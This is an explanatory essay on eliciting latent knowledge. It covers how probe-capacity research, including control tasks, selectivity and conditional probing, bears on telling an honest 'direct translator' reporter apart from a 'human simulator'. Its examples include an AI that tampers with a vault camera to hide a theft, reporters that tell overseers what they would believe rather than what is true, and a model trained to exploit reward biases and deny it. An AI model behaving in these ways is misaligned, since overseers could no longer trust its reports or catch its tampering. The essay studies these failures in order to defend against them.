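# Reporter capacity in eliciting latent knowledge and what research on probe complexity says about it

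## Probes, reporters and two ways of giving the same answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things the people questioning it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, published the problem in December 2021. ARC saw the core difficulty as learning a mapping from the AI's model of the world to a human's.

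The natural approach is to attach a second, smaller model that reads the first one's internal state and answers questions from it. Researchers who study language models had worked with such models, which they call probes, for several years before ELK had a name. They had found that a powerful enough probe can produce right answers that depend little on the model it reads, and they developed several ways to measure or limit what a probe does by itself. ELK has a related but worse problem, and whether these methods help with it depends on how similar the two problems are.

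### What a probe is

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The activations for an input are the network's representation of that input. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the difference between nouns and verbs. The researcher freezes the model, runs sentences through it, records the activations for each word and pairs them with the correct part of speech. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the part of speech from the activations alone. The probe's score is its accuracy on held-out words, which come from sentences not used to train the probe.

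In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the network as f, its activations at layer l for an input x as f_l(x), and the probe as a function g that maps f_l(x) to the property z. Training g leaves f unchanged, but the probe's score depends on g and its training data as well as on f. This dependence causes much of the later trouble.

Most probes follow one of two designs. A linear probe, softmax(Ah + b), multiplies the activations h by a matrix of weights A, adds a constant b and converts the result into probabilities. A multilayer probe, softmax(W₂ relu(W₁h)), adds a hidden layer in which relu sets negative numbers to zero, so it can combine signals in ways a linear probe cannot. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained both kinds on the language model ELMo to assign English words to 45 parts of speech. The linear probe got 97.2 per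 cent right, and a multilayer probe with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3. For every number in the representation, the linear probe has 45 weights and the multilayer probe has at least 1,000, so a more than twentyfold increase in size raised accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

A low probe score can also mislead. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the experimenters relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy in the fourth layer reached 99 per cent. The network had encoded the information all along, but by whose turn it was rather than by colour. Converting between the two requires working out whose turn it is and swapping the colours on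 every second move, which a linear probe cannot do.

Probes have since become practical tools. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists probes that read off truthfulness, detect deception and monitor for misuse in production systems, and attributes their appeal to how little extra computation they need, since the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same shift from diagnostic technique to active safety monitor. People act on the output of such probes, often with no independent way to check it, so the probes do the job that ELK gives to a reporter.

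### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem through an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A camera films the room, and an AI operates the vault's defences because they are too complicated for a person. The AI's central component is a predictor, a model trained to predict, from the footage so far, what the camera will show if the vault takes a given sequence of actions. People judge from the predicted footage whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted judgments.

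The search optimises the footage, so a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera so that it always shows a diamond, will score as well as one that protects the diamond. Extra cameras help until the AI's plans become sophisticated enough to defeat them too. Yet the predictor in some sense has information that the people lack, because it could hardly forecast the output of a hacked camera unless something in its computation represented the hacking.

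The reporter is meant to extract that fact. It is an additional part of the network that shares the predictor's computation of what is happening and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Christiano and colleagues first consider training it only on cases that people fully understand. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, and human labellers can follow everything that happens from the video and the list of actions. The cases can include tampering, as long as it is clumsy enough for the labellers to notice. Later, a stronger AI chooses actions whose consequences the predictor can work out but people cannot. The researchers hope the reporter will still answer honestly in these harder cases.

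"Latent" here means hidden from whoever asks the question. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and point out that the AI need not have better sensors than the person. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. Both have the same data, but the operator can't interpret the laser readings, while the drone may use them to work out the shape and distance of every object.

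"Knowledge" is harder to define, and Christiano and colleagues list signs of it rather than defining it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation tracks the fact in question and that the predictor makes better predictions because of it. A successful probe is not enough to establish this because, as Belinkov stresses, it shows that the activations carry information about a property but not whether the network uses that information.

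### The direct translator and the human simulator

To see how the training could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues imagine a simple world in which the predictor and the human both do inference in a Bayes net, a network of linked variables. Each variable, or node, stands for a feature of the situation, such as the diamond's location or a wire's voltage. Arrows show which variables depend on which, and each node comes with the probabilities of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and computing the probability of each value of the others.

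The predictor takes the first part of the video and the actions as given, infers everything else, and outputs its forecast of the second part. A human labeller has a network with different nodes. The labeller sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and answers the question from the relevant nodes.

The direct translator is one reporter that fits this world. It starts from the finished inference in the predictor's network and computes each human node from the predictor's nodes. The human might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond, sets the human node to the value that covers its location, and answers from that node.

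The human simulator takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part from the predictor. It runs the human's own inference on them to fill in the human's nodes with what a person would conclude, then answers from those nodes. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as giving what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator as giving what the human *would* believe.

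To illustrate the difference, suppose that before seeing the second part of the video, the human gives a 90 per cent chance that the diamond stays put, 9 per cent that a thief takes it in plain view, and 1 per cent that a thief takes it while hidden by a faked picture.

In one human-labelled case, the weak AI leaves a door open and a robber walks out past the camera with the diamond. The footage fits only a theft in plain view, so the labeller answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator repeats this inference and gives the same answer. The direct translator searches the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond in the robber's pack, and also answers that it is gone. Neither reporter makes an error, so training does not correct either one.

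In a hard case, the stronger AI's actions exploit a fact about transistors that no human knows, and corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous. A robber takes the diamond, but the camera still shows it on its pedestal. A person watching this footage would rule out a theft in plain view and put the odds that the diamond is safe at 90 to 1. The human simulator therefore reports with 98.9 per cent confidence that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator again reports that it is in the robber's pack.

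If two reporters agree on every label of a given kind, adding more labels of that kind will not distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues have proved that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that it produces the honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues grant that real predictors will reason in messier ways than this. But they hold training methods to a worst-case standard, under which a method has to work however the predictor thinks, so they reject a method if it fails in one plausible simple world. Research on probes has no such standard and mostly reports how particular probes did on particular models, so a method can be respected there and still be rejected in ELK because of a single counterexample.

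### How far the two worries are the same

Hewitt and Liang state the language researchers' worry as a question. When a probe scores well, does the representation encode linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" If the representation preserves everything in the original sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post accompanying their paper, compares this to training a network to classify a camera's pictures, which nobody would take as evidence that the camera has learned to classify.

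The same post gives a toy example in which an invented language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a model's representation does not distinguish R from S. The activations do encode the identity of each word, as real activations usually do. A probe with enough capacity can therefore memorise which words are R and which are S, and score well on a distinction that is absent from the model's representation.

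The human simulator is much like that probe. Each reads something the representation contains anyway (the word for the probe, the predicted footage for the simulator) and computes the rest itself, and an observer who sees only correct answers will credit that computation to the model underneath. The human simulator would give the same answers on top of any predictor that forecast the same video, even one that represented the events in the room quite differently.

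The consequences of the mistake differ, though. A probe that has memorised the parts of speech still works well as a tagger, and the mistake only undermines a scientific claim about the representation. A human simulator gives false answers in exactly the cases where a reporter is needed.

A memorising probe and a human simulator also work differently. The probe stores an arbitrary list with one entry per word, so it is useless for words that were not in its training data. A human simulator contains a procedure for reasoning, which it can apply to footage unlike any in its training without having memorised a single case. A reporter could therefore be poor at memorising and still simulate a human very well. This is a problem for remedies such as Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives words random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise.

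A limit on the reporter's capacity tight enough to exclude the human simulator might also exclude the direct translator. The usual case for simple probes assumes that the less a probe does, the more its success reflects the representation, but in ELK the honest reporter may have a lot to do. Translating the Othello network's representation required only swapping colours on alternate moves, and a linear probe could not do even that. Christiano and colleagues worry about predictors whose concepts don't match human ones at all, which they call an ontology mismatch. The direct translator for such a predictor could be large and complex.

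### Capacity

The capacity of a probe or reporter is what it can compute or memorise by itself, but the word covers several things that are easily confused. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) draw two helpful distinctions in *Pareto Probing*.

A complexity measure may describe a family of models, meaning every function that a given design could compute under some setting of its weights, or one learned model, with the weights that training found. For example, a trained probe with 1,000 hidden units may have memorised very little, even though it belongs to a family that can memorise a great deal.

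The other distinction is between a hard limit and a learning bias. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten makes the network unable to represent some functions, whatever data it is trained on. With a penalty on large weights, the network can still represent those functions, but training is less likely to arrive at them. Pimentel and colleagues use "capacity" only for the hard limit, though the word is used more loosely to cover both.

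To help with ELK, a restriction on the reporter would have to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. A design with enough capacity for the direct translator of a large predictor may well have enough for a model of human reasoning too. If so, measuring the design's capacity doesn't reveal which reporter training has produced. A hard limit on capacity separates the two only if the direct translator fits within it and the human simulator doesn't. A regulariser, which is a penalty added in training to favour one kind of solution among those that fit the data equally well, is a learning bias and leaves both reporters possible. It favours the direct translator only if the human simulator incurs the larger penalty.

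## What the training labels can and cannot decide

A regulariser is worth using only if the labels alone can't make training produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. Training lowers a reporter's loss, which grows as its answers depart from the labels, but these two reporters have the same loss on human-labelled cases. Better labelling might still distinguish them, though Friedl and colleagues have worked out conditions under which it doesn't.

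### Honesty and truthfulness in a causal diagram

They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables and arrows like the Bayes nets of the SmartVault, but with two extra kinds of node. A decision node represents the AI's answer, and a utility node represents the score that answer earns in training. An arrow into the decision marks something the AI can see when it answers. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers have no record of it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the score, and training cannot directly reward a correct answer about whether the sun shone.

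Training covers some range of circumstances, which Friedl and colleagues call distributions. A move to a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge changes the distribution. An AI is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its answers earn the highest expected score on each of them.

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the actual value of the variable being asked about. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the AI has observed. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes pass on a wrong call, and that call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers are the same when the AI is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the answer. So when developers know the true answer, rewarding truthful answers is a reasonable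 way to reward honesty.

The definitions assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question is about one of those variables. They therefore do not cover ontology mismatch. If the predictor had no variable for the diamond's location, the definition of honesty would not apply to a question about it. The negative results hold even though these assumptions make the problem easier.

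### When the judge makes mistakes

In the diagram, a judge scores each answer 1 if it matches the judge's own best guess and 0 otherwise. An AI that always gives the judge's best guess is an "evaluation simulator". The human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose judge is a person.

Theorem 5.1 of Friedl and colleagues applies when the judge makes *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning that for at least one question, the verdict the AI should expect, given what it sees, differs from the answer that is most likely true. For example, a judge who always mistakes a photograph held up to the camera for the real room makes a learnable mistake. If the judge instead mislabels one case in fifty at random, the mistakes aren't learnable, because the AI's best guess about the verdict is still the true answer.

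Under this premise, every robustly capable AI is dishonest. To earn the highest score, it must give the verdict it expects from the human, and an AI that is capable across all circumstances has an accurate enough model of the world to believe something else. The proof assumes that the best way of answering varies with the circumstances and that answers affect nothing in the world except the score. Christiano and colleagues had informally noted the same tendency: if the human ever errs, a reporter that copies the error scores better in training. A regulariser could still lead training to select the direct translator, but only if the advantage it gave the translator outweighed the total penalty, in bits, for the labels the translator gets "wrong".

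### When the judge makes none

The judge may instead be right about every case in training and err only in some circumstances that training did not cover. By Theorem 5.2, a training strategy may still produce the evaluation simulator in this case if it is indifferent between all AIs that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

The proof compares a scoring rule that rewards the true answer with one that rewards agreement with the judge. As long as the judge is right, the same answers are optimal under both. An AI that maximises agreement with the judge everywhere therefore earns a perfect score in training, and an indifferent strategy may output it. But that AI gives the wrong answer in cases the judge would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that learns from an engineer's labels whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the AI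 may have learned to predict the engineer's opinion, which is wrong when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

A training strategy consists of a score, a way of sampling cases and a learning algorithm. It is "indifferent" between two AIs if, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either one. Friedl and colleagues give an example of a strategy that is not indifferent. It keeps training until the AI reaches some threshold of capability, so it favours an AI above the threshold over one below it.

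Given indifference, the strategy may output any capable AI, including the simulator, which the proof shows to be capable. This doesn't establish how likely the simulator is. Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, might strongly favour the honest reporter even though nobody has shown that it does. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the hopeful case: neural networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training, so if a model already has a concept of the truth, that concept may be the simplest fit to the labels. But the phrase "for all the developers know" makes indifference partly a matter of the developers' ignorance, and a tendency that nobody has demonstrated gives them no guarantee.

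A penalty on the reporter's internals falls outside the theorem because two reporters that give the same answers can differ in their weights, activations or running time, and so receive different penalties. A score computed only from their answers would be the same for both. If their losses are equal, training that minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty selects the reporter with the lower penalty. Friedl and colleagues therefore limit their claim to strategies that depend only on behaviour. However, a penalty that favours the human simulator also falls outside the theorem.

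### What the activations add to the labels

A calculation about information reaches the same limit without any assumptions about capable agents or learning algorithms. Let Y be the label, O everything the judge sees, and Z the predictor's activations. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to state the label, and H(Y|O) is the number still needed by someone who knows O. The bits that Z saves for someone who already knows O are the conditional mutual information:

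I(Y;Z|O) = H(Y|O) − H(Y|O,Z)

If the judge decides every label from O by a fixed rule, then O determines Y and H(Y|O) = 0. Knowing Z as well cannot raise this entropy, and entropy cannot be negative, so H(Y|O,Z) = 0 and therefore I(Y;Z|O) = 0. This holds for any Z, and so for any predictor and any layer.

The following table works through the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" for a judge who sees only the footage.

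| Case | Footage (O) | Diamond's location in the activations (Z) | Judge's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing happens | Diamond in place | Pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Theft in plain view | Empty pedestal | Robber's pack | No | No | No |
| 3. Clumsy tampering | Photograph with a torn corner | Robber's pack | No | No | No |
| 4. Hidden tampering | Diamond in place | Robber's pack | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

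If the training set consists of the first three cases, each equally common, the entropy of the labels is 0.92 bits. The activations provide all of that information, since "pedestal" always goes with yes and "robber's pack" with no, so a probe could score 100 per cent. But the footage also provides all of it, so the activations add no information about the labels that the footage lacks.

The effect of adding the fourth case depends on who labels it. If the judge labels it "yes" from the footage, the footage still determines every label, so the activations still add nothing. Worse, the direct translator now gets one label in four wrong, while the human simulator gets none wrong. Suppose instead that someone who knows about the theft labels it "no". The footage shows the diamond in place in half the cases, and in those cases the label is equally likely to be yes or no. The footage therefore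 leaves ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label, which the activations resolve, so I(Y;Z|O) = 0.5. The direct translator gets the fourth label right, and the human simulator gets it wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for solving ELK, discusses a pair of worlds like cases 1 and 4. Only the direct translator answers differently in the two worlds, so one could, without any labels, reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a bad reporter can earn this reward by using the activations as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the footage.

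### Conditional probing with the judge's view as the baseline

Research on probes has a method for measuring what a representation adds to something simpler. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a baseline B joined to the representation φ(X), and another on the same baseline joined to a string of zeros. The result is the difference in performance:

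Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The older practice was to train one probe on the representation alone and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the baseline probe's score from the other's. This penalizes a representation for lacking information the baseline already has. When the baseline was word embeddings that ignore context, the older comparison suggested that the language model RoBERTa loses information about parts of speech in its later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the embeddings was fading, while the rest persisted much deeper into the network.

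Applied to ELK, the method takes what the judge sees (O) as the baseline and measures what the activations add. On human-labelled cases, by the derivation, they add zero for any family of probes that includes the judge's rule for getting from O to the label. This result needs no experiment, and it is not evidence that the predictor lacks knowledge.

With a weaker family of probes, adding the activations to the footage can give a positive result. Hewitt and colleagues measure *usable* information, which defines entropy as the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any probe in a chosen family can reach. This equals ordinary entropy only if the family contains every possible function. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same ordinary information about the document's topic, but a linear probe can use only the plain text. Similarly, a linear probe might fail to find the diamond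 from the raw pixels of the footage, and would do better with the activations added.

Such a gain shows that the predictor has computed something the probe could not. But in every labeled example, the diamond is where a viewer would think it is, so an activation that tracks either the diamond's actual location or the viewer's belief could produce the gain. The difference matters for real probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth did poorly on tests where the true answer was the one the user did not expect.

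Usable information also corrects a simplification in the table. In the original SmartVault, the judge sees everything from which the predictor computes its activations. If that computation is deterministic, O determines Z, and I(Y;Z|O) is zero for any labels, even true ones. The predictor's only advantage is then what it can work out from the shared data, as with the drone that can interpret its laser readings. Ordinary information does not measure that advantage, because its definition puts no limit on computation.

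### Labels from a better-informed judge

The derivation assumes that labels come from what the judge sees, but developers can get them from other sources. For example, they could hire someone to steal the diamond and hide the theft behind a faked picture, then label the case "no" from their own records. The fourth case then has a correct label, which penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer.

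Christiano and colleagues consider a version in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and supplies the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer who happens to check 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong because it reports no tampering, while the direct translator reports the tampering.

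They reply that the reporter may learn to simulate a better judge. People can understand the operator's trick, so a simulated human who patiently checks all hundred vulnerabilities would find it. The simulator can draw on the predictor, which has already identified the hack. In the notation above, let O⁺ be everything the operator knows. Then H(Y|O⁺) = 0, and the same derivation shows that the activations add no information about Y beyond O⁺. The improved simulator fits every staged label but still fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

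The same objection applies to hidden sensors. Developers could install extra cameras, leave them out of the predictor's task and show their recordings only to the judge. But the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the reporter can also predict these recordings and answer as a human would after seeing them all. A commenter on the post wrote this simulator as H₂(A, S₁, P(A, S₁)), where A is the actions, S₁ the known sensor's readings, P a prediction of the hidden sensor's readings, and H₂ what a human would conclude from all of these. The commenter objected that developers control the data and can exclude the hidden sensors from it. That may work for the predictor's data, but the reporter's labels depend on the hidden readings, so training on those labels encourages the reporter to learn P.

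Christiano and colleagues consider two more proposals and an objection to each. First, AI assistants could help people do science faster, so that the operator can stage tampering based on new discoveries. But gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process that people can follow, which would leave the predictor ahead of the best judge that the same amount of compute can produce. Second, developers could search directly for the changes to the human's own network that give the best predictions. But the best network might have no node for "diamond", so nobody could use it to label anything.

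These objections concern the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues would still use deliberately tricky cases in practice because they expect them to catch many bad reporters. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, give some reason to agree. They trained an add-on to a language model to review the model's own answers. The labels came from another AI, which had more information than an outside reviewer would because it compared the model's answers with and without a hidden instruction to misbehave. They tested the add-on on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. It caught 96.6 per cent of the bad answers, against 46.1 per cent for an ordinary model that read the same answers but had no access to the first model's internal states. Some of the add-on's reviews named the invented biases, which were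 not in its own training data. A simulator of the labelling AI, limited to the information that AI had, could hardly have named them. But people can easily understand the biases once someone points them out, so the result doesn't rule out a simulator of a still better-informed judge.

Labels taken from records can penalize an honest reporter, because they track what happened rather than what the predictor believes. If the operator's trick fools the predictor too, the direct translator reports the predictor's false belief and is marked wrong. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a related effect in language models trained to admit their false answers. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, training it to make admissions that matched the truth largely stopped honesty from spreading to other tasks. Training it to make admissions that matched its own belief restored much of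 that spread. Staged cases therefore work best when the predictor knows what happened and the ordinary judge does not, but developers have to find such cases before they have a reporter they can trust.

Harris and colleagues try to make use of the model's simulation of judges. During training they give the model a description of how easily swayed its judge is, and afterwards they ask it to answer for a stricter judge than any described in training. The task was to check a user's answers to one-digit sums, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with the user. The model accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong answers after ordinary training and 21.6 per cent after training with the descriptions, though three of nine training runs failed to learn the strict behaviour. A model can work out what a strict judge of simple sums would conclude. In a hard ELK case, the description would have to be of a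 judge who knows everything the predictor knows, and the developers would have no labels from such a judge to check how the reporter had interpreted the description.

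## Control tasks and selectivity

Labels on easy cases cannot determine which reporter will come out of training, so the reporter's design has to help. Hewitt and Liang proposed testing a probe's design by training the same kind of probe on a second task, which it can learn only by memorising, and seeing how well it does.

### How a control task works

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "run", and a word token is one occurrence of that word in a text. In real part-of-speech tagging, tokens of one type can have different labels, since "run" is a verb in some sentences and a noun in others. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly drew one of the 45 tags for each word type, in proportion to the tags' frequency in the real data. They gave that tag to all the type's tokens, so "run" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence.

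ELMo cannot have learned these labels, because they have nothing to do with English and did not exist during its training. A probe can still learn them by identifying each word from ELMo's activations and outputting the label that word had in the probe's training data. This also works on held-out sentences, as long as the word occurred in that data. If each occurrence of a word had its own random label instead, no probe could do better than guessing on held-out sentences.

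Hewitt and Liang train a design separately on each task and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They ran the test on ELMo's first layer, with nearly 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English text. Besides tagging, they tried dependency edge prediction, in which the probe predicts which word each word depends on. In "the red car stopped", for example, "red" depends on "car". The control version randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, so that its tokens always attach to themselves, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. The simplest probe for this task was a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix of weights.

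| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

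The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by 21.6 percentage points on the control task for tagging. Its tiny lead on the real task may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2 points, so most of that ability was unnecessary for tagging.

Predicting dependency edges required a probe with more capacity. After Hewitt and Liang tuned every design for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers reached 92.8 per cent accuracy, against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure, and that researchers may sometimes have reason to prefer a less selective probe.

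Small hidden layers were an effective limit on memorising. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked, but only at some settings. Training on less data worked for tagging, probably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. However, it made probes much worse at predicting dependency edges. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, had little effect on tagging. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe's input and hidden layers during training, was the most popular limit at the time. It lowered the selectivity of the larger tagging probe from 4.5 to 4.1 but raised that of the bilinear probe from 6.6 to 16.7.

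Dropout may do poorly on tagging because a probe that has memorised the control labels has little gap between training and held-out accuracy, which is the gap researchers normally use dropout to narrow. The gap is small because a word has the same control label in both sets of data.

Finding a selective multilayer probe thus requires a search over settings. Voita and Titov (2020) avoid this search in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* by measuring codelengths on the same control task. Control tasks have nevertheless become a routine check. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list them among the standards for work with probes in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, and take high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

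### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table with no trained weights can solve the control task as well as any probe. The table returns the tag the word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Tuning for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. But people also have to memorise words one by one when they learn a language, and Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising.

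They also rejected the distinction between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that has learned the task. In their view, the purpose of a probe is to estimate the mutual information between the label T and the representation R, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R). A probe's average loss is never lower than H(T|R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, regardless of the probe's size.

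Instead of randomising the labels, they simplify the representation with a *control function*, c. In one experiment, R was the activations of the language model BERT, which depend on the whole sentence, and c replaced them with a fixed vector for each word. The *gain* is the information about the label that this replacement removes:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

For English parts of speech, the estimated gain was only 0.16 bits, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag. The estimate was negative in six of the eleven languages tested. The true gain can't be negative, so these results reflect the probes' imperfect fit.

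Because c takes only R as input, the gain equals I(T;R|c(R)). In ELK, c could map the predictor's activations Z to what the judge sees, O. The gain for the labels Y would then be I(Y;Z|O), which is zero whenever the judge decides the labels from O by a fixed rule.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They write a probe's loss as

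loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

where KL(p‖q) measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p of the labels given R. A low loss can come from a representation that is rich in information or from a probe that fits the task closely, and the loss alone does not distinguish them.

They also argued that selectivity, if measured by loss, is equivalent to the gain for choosing probes. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, so that a probe can learn only how common each label is. This excludes the differences that selectivity measures. Hewitt and Liang's labels do not fit the assumption. They drew one tag for each word, so anything that identified the word also determined its tag, which allowed their probes to reach 71 to 93 per cent on the control task.

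The experiments are not much more convincing. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both measures and found rank correlations of 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement, because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same measure correlated about as weakly. But correlations this low mean that choosing a probe by one measure could easily give a different result from choosing by the other.

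### Control accuracy depends on the model too

Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where most of the success did not. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed, trained 200 input vectors to place before each sentence, and read the label from GPT-2's prediction of the next token instead of from a separate classifier.

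Prompting was tested on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights to see how much of the tagging task the method learns by itself. It tagged 13.1 per cent of words correctly, barely better than the 12.6 per cent from always guessing the most common tag. On the same model, a linear probe reached 38.8 per cent and a multilayer probe 47.9 per cent. By this test, prompting was the least able of the three to learn the task itself.

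The control task gave the opposite ranking. With the pretrained GPT-2, prompting scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, compared with 69.58 for the multilayer probe and 48.75 for the linear probe, so prompting was the least selective of the three. With random weights, its control accuracy fell to 7.66 per cent. Prompting therefore relied mostly on the pretrained weights to memorise the random labels, even though those labels were not part of pretraining.

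ELMo's layers show a milder version of the effect. The same linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on the control task from the first layer and 65.2 per cent from the second, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. This matters for ELK because the reporter can draw on what the predictor has already computed, so even a reporter with few weights of its own might memorise a great deal or simulate a human.

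### A control for a particular rival

A control task tests one rival explanation of a probe's success, and researchers can choose which. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from single points in the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering. They inserted these activations into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. They used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied activations.

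On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. But copying works more often from early points in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting each point's position.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test how much of a probe's success comes from position. The first gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by detecting the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can do no better than predict each position's success rate. Probes trained on these controls averaged 0.615 and 0.552, well below the real probe, so position cannot account for all of the real probe's success.

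### What selectivity reveals about a reporter

In ELK, a reporter could also work as a lookup table, storing an answer for each scene it recognises. Developers could test for this by assigning each recurring scene a random "yes" or "no" and training a reporter of the same design on those labels. If it learns them easily, the original reporter's good answers on human-labelled cases may also be stored answers, which will be useless when a stronger AI does something new. Small hidden layers and weight decay would be reasonable limits on the reporter's capacity to try.

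This part of the method carries over to ELK, but high selectivity does not show that a reporter is honest. Suppose developers have many recordings of each of 1,000 scenes and compare a large reporter design with a small one. They choose the small design because it is more selective, then train it twice from different starting weights. One run produces the direct translator and the other produces the human simulator. The numbers in this table are invented.

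| Reporter | Human-labelled cases (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity | Hidden tampering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large design: lookup table | 98 | 95 | 3 | 50 |
| Small design: direct translator | 98 | 56 | 42 | 97 |
| Small design: human simulator | 98 | 56 | 42 | 2 |

The control task correctly penalises the lookup table, which can only guess in new scenes. It does not distinguish the other two reporters from each other, because the score on random labels comes from a separate training run and measures only the reporter's design. A design that is bad at memorising can still learn to simulate a human. Regularisers that narrow the gap between training and held-out accuracy don't help either, since the human simulator is equally accurate on both as long as people can judge the cases.

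High selectivity may still indicate that the representation encodes the labelled property, as Barez and colleagues hold. But when humans label the cases, that property could be either the diamond's location or a viewer's belief about it.

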